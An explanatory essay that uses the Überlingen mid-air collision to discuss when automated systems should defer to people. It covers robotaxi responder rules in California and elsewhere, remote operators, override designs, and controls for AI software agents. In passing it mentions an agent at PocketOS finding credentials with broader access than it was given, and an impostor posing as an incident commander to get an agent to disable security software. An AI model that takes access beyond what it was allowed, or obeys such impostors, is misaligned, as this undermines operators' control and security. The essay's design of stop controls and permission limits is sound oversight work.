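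On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen, by Lake Constance. Both carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. If two aircraft with TCAS are about to collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the last minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

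Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet. Forty-three seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. Just as they began descending, TCAS told them to climb and told the Boeing's pilots to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system was telling them to climb. The pilot in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The controller repeated his instruction and said the other aircraft was to their right, when it was coming from their left. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended until they collided.

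The Tupolev's crew had deferred to the person in charge, and their operations manual also gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. But the controller had less information than TCAS. He was covering two workstations alone while guiding a delayed flight to a nearby airport. Maintenance work had disabled his visual collision warning and, until less than a minute before the collision, his direct phone lines. His radar refreshed every 12 seconds, whereas TCAS recalculated every second. TCAS did not send its advice to the ground, and he missed the Boeing's radio message that it was descending.

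Simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed each other safely if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. They would probably also have been safe if both had followed the controller. He had given the Boeing no new instruction, so it would have stayed at 36,000 feet, about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev's altitude at the moment of the collision. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The accident is therefore a better argument for deciding in advance which has priority than for always trusting machines over people.

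In 1997, the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, sent governments training objectives that required pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller, because the controller might not know about its advice. But not everyone had this guidance, and BFU found that the rules as a whole were incomplete and partly contradictory. Two months after the collision, ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter to governments, urged them to make the priority clear in their own rules. It also cited a near-collision over Japan in 2001 that had injured passengers and crew. ICAO changed its regulations in November 2003, according to the aviation site MiGFlug's *Überlingen*.

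The current British rule, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the system's advice at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless that would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They must tell the controller as soon as their workload allows, deviate no more than necessary, and return to the controller's instructions when the conflict is over. Until then, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. According to safety advice reported by FlightGlobal, pilots also shouldn't trust their eyes over the system, because they may be looking at the wrong aircraft. EASA's *SIB 2013-11R1* (2013), a bulletin from the European regulator, warned that some crews might read their manuals as permission to trust their eyes instead.

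This exception to human authority is narrow. In the version ICAO described in 2002, TCAS advised pilots to climb or descend only 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest to each other, and gave no such advice near the ground. Warnings about hitting the ground took priority over TCAS advice. A pilot still carries out the manoeuvre, and UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* leaves her responsible for taking whatever action will best prevent a collision.

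A robotaxi needs a similar exception. If an officer waves it forward and a child runs into its path, it should brake, because it may have detected the child before the officer did and there is no time to ask. It should then show why it has stopped and continue as soon as the way is clear.

Software agents have a much weaker case for overriding people. They usually have minutes to ask, and the outage tests showed that their judgement is less reliable. A company might still let an automatic safeguard block one well-understood danger, such as a command that would delete the last backup, until a second engineer confirms the command.

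Überlingen also shows why a system should plan for people who don't do what it predicts. Before the collision, engineers had developed a modification to TCAS that could reverse its advice when circumstances changed. BFU reports that this change would have switched the Boeing crew's instruction from descend to climb, and that the aircraft would have missed each other if the crew had complied. Similarly, a robotaxi that predicts an ambulance will pass on the left should keep checking that it does.

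### Conflicting orders, impostors and people in danger

Responders sometimes give contradictory instructions. A firefighter may hold up her palm to a robotaxi while a police officer behind it waves it on. The best argument for obeying the firefighter is that a car that stops by mistake can still move later, but an injury to the crew can't be undone. The best argument against doing so is that the car would then always obey "stop" over "go", even when it might be blocking an ambulance. The car should not go any further into the scene, but it could pull aside or back away if neither responder has forbidden it. It should also announce that it has received conflicting instructions, since the responders may not have noticed each other.

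In software incidents, the incident commander settles conflicting orders. OpenAI tells its models that a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank. This makes sense when one user changes her mind, but with two engineers it favours whoever spoke last, who may not know about the first instruction. An agent that receives contradictory orders from two responders should pause and show both to the commander.

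Impostors are harder to deal with. Someone in a high-visibility jacket could wave a robotaxi into an alley to rob its passenger, and an intruder could pose as an incident commander to get an agent to switch off security software. Demanding proof of identity every time would slow down real responders, who are in a hurry. In Dallas, a request for a badge number prolonged the delay. Urgency is not evidence either way, because an impostor would also claim that there was an emergency. OpenAI tells its models to apply higher-ranking rules the same way even when someone claims that thousands will die.

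The proof a system requires before it follows an instruction should depend on how much harm could result if the person is lying. Almost anyone should be able to make one driverless car stop or move ten metres out of the way. Unlocking the doors, taking a passenger somewhere new or stopping a whole fleet should require confirmation through a separate channel. An agent could pause its own routine work for anyone on the engineering team, but should check with a known contact before it deletes data or gives someone new access. If the agent's job is to block intruders, even pausing can do harm, since an intruder would be likely to ask for it. Such an agent should keep its defences running while it checks.

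The strongest objection to deference is that it can leave people in danger. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, received a collision warning more than two minutes before the Überlingen crash. The aircraft were Zurich's responsibility, so they tried eleven times to phone Zurich but couldn't get through. They could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they couldn't reach.

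Their rule has some merit. A second controller giving orders to the same aircraft could have added to the confusion, and the BFU could not establish whether either crew was listening to that frequency. But outsiders can give a warning without giving orders, so a rule that keeps them from taking control should still let them report a danger, especially when the person in charge can't be reached.

An AI system can make the same distinction. If a firefighter orders a robotaxi to leave and it detects an injured person lying behind it, it should refuse to reverse and announce why. If it is carrying a passenger who has collapsed, it should tell the firefighter before leaving, because a paramedic may be thirty metres away. An agent told to stop restoring a database could reply that stopping now will leave half the records missing and that finishing will take four minutes. If the engineer repeats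 the order, the agent should stop, because she may have just found out that the backup is corrupt.

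## How can responders take command of an automated system?

A robotaxi designed to obey firefighters needs a way to receive their instructions. A firefighter can wave at the car, phone the company, talk to remote staff through the car's speakers, or get in and drive. A dispatcher can order a whole fleet out of an area. Some cars may also have a switch that disables the automation.

| Means | Time | What it depends on | Cars controlled | How it fails in a large emergency |
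|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signals | Seconds, if the car responds | The car recognising the signal and being able to comply | One, or a short queue | Most junctions have no officer |
| Telephone line | 30 seconds to get an answer under California's rules, then the time to move the car | Free staff and a working phone network | Usually one per call | Callers wait on hold |
| Voice contact through the car | The same 30 seconds, though the exchange in Dallas took three and a half minutes | Free staff and the car's own connection | One | Staff are overloaded, or the connection fails |
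| Driving by hand | About 90 seconds in Austin, about 30 minutes near Redwood City | Access to the car, a steering wheel and pedals | One | There are more stuck cars than people to drive them |
| Digital order to leave or avoid an area | Two minutes for the company to pass it on, then the drive out | The company receiving the order, and cars that can move | A whole fleet | Stuck cars stay put, and the others add to traffic |
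| Switch that disables automation | Probably seconds | A switch on the car, and a responder who knows where it is | One | Someone has to reach every car, and a disabled car may still block the road |

Hand signals would be the best method for a single car if they worked reliably. On 20 November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over how they handled closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person was directing traffic. Hogan asks in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* what a car should do if it loses sight of the officer, or if the officer sends it onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. The second situation could easily arise in California, which has barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways.

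Only a digital order can control many cars at once. During the San Francisco blackout, people had to retrieve at least 63 Waymos by hand. At ten minutes a car, that would be more than ten hours of work. A single digital order could have kept other cars from entering the area, but it would not have freed those 63.

### California's rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, partly to carry out a 2024 state law. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers commercial services such as Waymo's. The main duties it sets out towards responders began on 1 July and apply to driverless vehicles rated at up to 10,000 pounds when loaded.

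A company must certify that it runs a dedicated phone line for responders, answered within 30 seconds by a remote staff member who knows the vehicle's situation. An official near the car must be able to reach remote staff just as fast through its voice system. The company also needs staff who can immobilise the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs.

The regulation sets no deadline for moving the car. In Dallas, most of the delay came after the deputy reached a remote assistant, so a company could repeat that exchange and still meet both 30-second limits.

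California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also lets police, fire crews and dispatchers send a company an emergency geofencing message, which identifies an area by an address, junction or coordinates. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area for as long as the official specifies. A city has to arrange this in advance, because a company has 30 business days to explain how to send it these messages.

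California's regulation gives a company two minutes to direct its cars to leave an area. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* overstates this by saying the company must get the cars out in that time. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) does say that cars already inside must exit, and that the company's permit may be restricted or suspended for a violation.

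Police have also been able to cite driverless cars for traffic violations since 1 July. The company must send the citation to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that a citation carries no specific penalty. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's documents and doesn't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV depends on companies to report their own citations.

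The DMV's new powers over permits are probably a stronger incentive. Under the old rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now also cut a company's fleet, area or hours, keep its cars off certain types of road, or require a person aboard. The freeway order against Waymo in November was this kind of partial restriction.

A second law, SB 1246, adds to these rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Companies will have to provide a contact who can help at the scene, warn local authorities when a whole system fails, and report how quickly they respond to incidents, according to the summary of the bill passed by the legislature in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese.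 IBTimes UK reports that the stronger duties to support responders start in 2028.

Lawmakers loosened the bill's response-time requirement as they revised it. The first version required a technician at the scene within ten minutes, which Reason Foundation criticised for ignoring geography and traffic. An analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* describes a change to 20 minutes in at least 90 per cent of cases. A later California State Assembly analysis describes a version that directed the DMV to set guidelines for reasonable response times.

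### Are companies complying?

There appear to be no public figures on how quickly companies have answered responders since July. To test driverless cars in California, a company must certify that the cars can detect responders and react to them as the law requires. The November recall suggests that certification alone doesn't guarantee much, since Waymo's cars still had trouble with people directing traffic.

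California's new reports on stuck vehicles will help, but they will miss many of the stops that hold up responders. Companies with commercial fleets report every quarter, starting with July to September 2026, and those testing driverless cars report monthly. They must state how long each stop lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. But according to the Assembly committee, a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely.

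The reports would therefore have left out nearly all of Waymo's long stops during the blackout, because the cars then drove on unaided. They would also leave out the queue of Waymos that held up ambulances in Austin, if those cars drove off by themselves after remote staff answered. A better rule would count every stop that delays a responder, however it ends.

### Texas, Britain and Germany

Texas is introducing its own rules after robotaxis there blocked responders. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) lists licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. California requires a plan too, and also sets a time limit for answering calls. A fire crew can learn from a plan whom to call and how to move a car, but the plan doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer within 30 seconds.

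Britain's guidance for its pilot scheme requires the vehicle itself to follow directions from authorised people. This is closer to what a firefighter needs, because she can direct the car without making a phone call. It is also harder to achieve, as Waymo's recall shows.

Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas, requires a person, called the technical supervisor, who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and approve manoeuvres for it. This makes clear who has the power to stop the car, but that person may be many miles from the officer who needs it moved.

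### What Markey's inquiry found about remote staff

Most of these arrangements rely on remote staff, and the companies say little about them. In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about these staff. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven refused to say how often staff help their cars.

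Waymo was the only company with remote assistants overseas, and half of its assistants worked there. It requires them to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. The DMV told the Assembly committee that California accepts foreign licences. SB 1246 will require remote drivers to live in the United States and hold an American licence. This may not affect Waymo's overseas staff, because they give advice and don't steer.

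Markey also asked how long a signal takes to travel between car and staff. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those overseas. Nuro reported 200. May Mobility's delay averaged 100 to 140 but could reach 500, and Zoox's worst case was 333. Motional's signals took 300 milliseconds from the car and 80 back to it. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

These delays matter most when someone drives the car remotely. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla lets its staff drive remotely at up to 10 mph, and at that speed a car moves about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. For a stationary car waiting for advice, an extra tenth of a second hardly matters compared with the three and a half minutes in Dallas. A fire chief would learn more from the number of staff per car and the longest wait for an answer,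 but the inquiry produced neither figure.

Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. Markey's office doubts this because a Waymo illegally passed a school bus on a remote assistant's mistaken advice. The safeguard could also block correct advice in an emergency. Waymo said its software can reject suggestions it classifies as inappropriate, which might include an instruction to cross a solid line at an officer's request.

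Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, while accepting that it isn't inherently unsafe and may be an important backup.

### Should responders need the company's permission?

Adam Wood, retired from San Francisco's fire department, wants police, firefighters and paramedics to be able to move a driverless car without contacting a remote operator. Citizen Portal's *First responders say robotaxis can block emergency access* (2026) summarises what he told a state Senate committee in March. He said that dozens of driverless cars stood at junctions for between 20 minutes and almost an hour during the December blackout.

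California doesn't require autonomous vehicles to have a manual override. The DMV's announcement lists access to manual override systems among the new requirements, but the regulation requires access only if a vehicle has such a system. Even then, it requires access for police and firefighters and doesn't mention ambulance crews. Each company must publish instructions for getting its cars out of the road, but those instructions may involve working with remote staff.

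SB 1246 goes a little further and, according to Cortese's summary, requires that a car can be disabled manually or remotely at a responder's request. A company could apparently comply by having its staff shut the car down during a phone call. Disabling a car also doesn't move it, so it could still block an ambulance.

Responders also object to having to deal with the cars at all. San Francisco's fire chief, for example, refused to "babysit" them. Responders want an override so they can move a car that is blocking them, but they want the company to look after it the rest of the time.

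Driverless-car companies opposed SB 1246, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)*. The case for keeping remote staff involved is that they can see through the car's cameras, speak to a passenger and guide a responder who has never handled that model. Companies also cite the training they give responders, but that training doesn't help much if a trained officer then has to wait on hold. One dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes during the blackout.

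Moving a stopped car can also be dangerous. In October 2023, another driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. That was a software error, and a responder standing beside the car might well have prevented it. Still, the instructions for moving a car by hand should tell people to look underneath first.

Misuse is the most serious objection. The Assembly committee notes that in 2023, activists disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods, so some people will misuse an easy way to stop a car. An override that let anyone drive the car away would be much worse, especially with a passenger inside.

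Checking identity reduces that risk but takes time. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from an impostor and each check takes a minute. Genuine responders would wait a total of 999 minutes, or more than 16 hours, for each impostor caught. That delay could be justified if the impostor would otherwise drive off with a passenger, but not if he could only move an empty car 50 metres down the street.

The override should therefore have limits. A responder could use a physical key or a code to move the car up to 50 metres at walking pace, without waiting for approval. The car would record the move and alert the company, whose staff could check her identity while she cleared the road. She would need their confirmation to drive further. Keys and codes will eventually be stolen, but a thief could use one only to move the car slowly over a short distance, and would be filmed doing it.

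A manual override would work without a phone network, so it would be most valuable in an earthquake. There would still be too few people to move the cars, so a fleet would need to clear most junctions by itself. A vehicle without a steering wheel would need some other control, such as a small joystick. Companies and fire departments could settle part of their dispute by timing how long crews take to clear a street on a training ground, with and without the company's help.

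### Who pays when public crews move private cars?

*Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026) points out that before SB 1246, robotaxi companies didn't have to send anyone when their cars crashed or blocked a road, which could leave local emergency crews to deal with the car. The public then pays for the crew's time, and anyone else who needs that crew has to wait.

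Robotaxis can burden responders even when no car is blocking anything. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep on his way home from a party in Los Angeles. A taxi driver would probably have woken him, but he woke to find firefighters opening the door.

SB 1246's fines return some money to local governments, but only after a car has blocked responders for more than 30 minutes. In August 2025, a driverless car got stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer needed about half an hour to get into it and move it. Even that might not have led to a fine, and the car in Dallas certainly wouldn't have.

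A flat charge each time a public crew has to move a car would cover the short blockages too. It would be like charging a driver for a tow, and it would give companies a reason to send their own technicians sooner. The charge shouldn't depend on proving that a patient suffered, because cities rarely have the evidence.

### Taking command of software

Engineers can control an AI agent with a stop command, limits on its permissions, and caps on how fast it can make changes. Checking who is giving the commands is easier than with a self-driving car on a street, because the engineers are usually signed in already. The controls must not depend on whatever has failed. In Amazon's October 2025 outage, engineers had to restore some of their internal tools before they could finish the repair.

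A stop control should cut off the agent's access from outside, so that it works even if the agent keeps running after being told to stop. The control also has to cancel any tasks the agent has scheduled and stop any other agents it has started. Engineers need a choice between stopping at once and stopping after the current step, because an immediate stop could leave a transfer of records half finished.

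Limiting agents' permissions prevents some damage before anyone has to intervene. When engineers declare an incident, the company's software could automatically stop all agents from changing the affected systems while letting them read logs. The incident commander could then restore narrow, temporary permissions to an agent she needs. These limits fail if an agent can find credentials with broader access elsewhere, as one did at PocketOS.

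Caps are for automation that has to act faster than people can approve its actions. Suppose a service has 100 servers and needs 70 to carry its traffic. During a recovery, 60 healthy servers fail their health checks. Uncapped failover would remove all 60 and overload the remaining 40. If failover is capped at 30 removals, it leaves 70 servers running and alerts an engineer.

A cap that is too low also does harm. If 25 servers really are broken and the cap is ten, 15 of the 90 servers still in use are broken, and about one request in six fails until someone approves more removals. The cap should therefore match the service's spare capacity, which shrinks when traffic is heavy.

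Amazon's engineers had to switch off failover altogether, and the company now plans to limit how much capacity each load balancer can remove. That should help, but many load balancers could each stay within their limit and together still remove too much, so a large service also needs a limit on the total.
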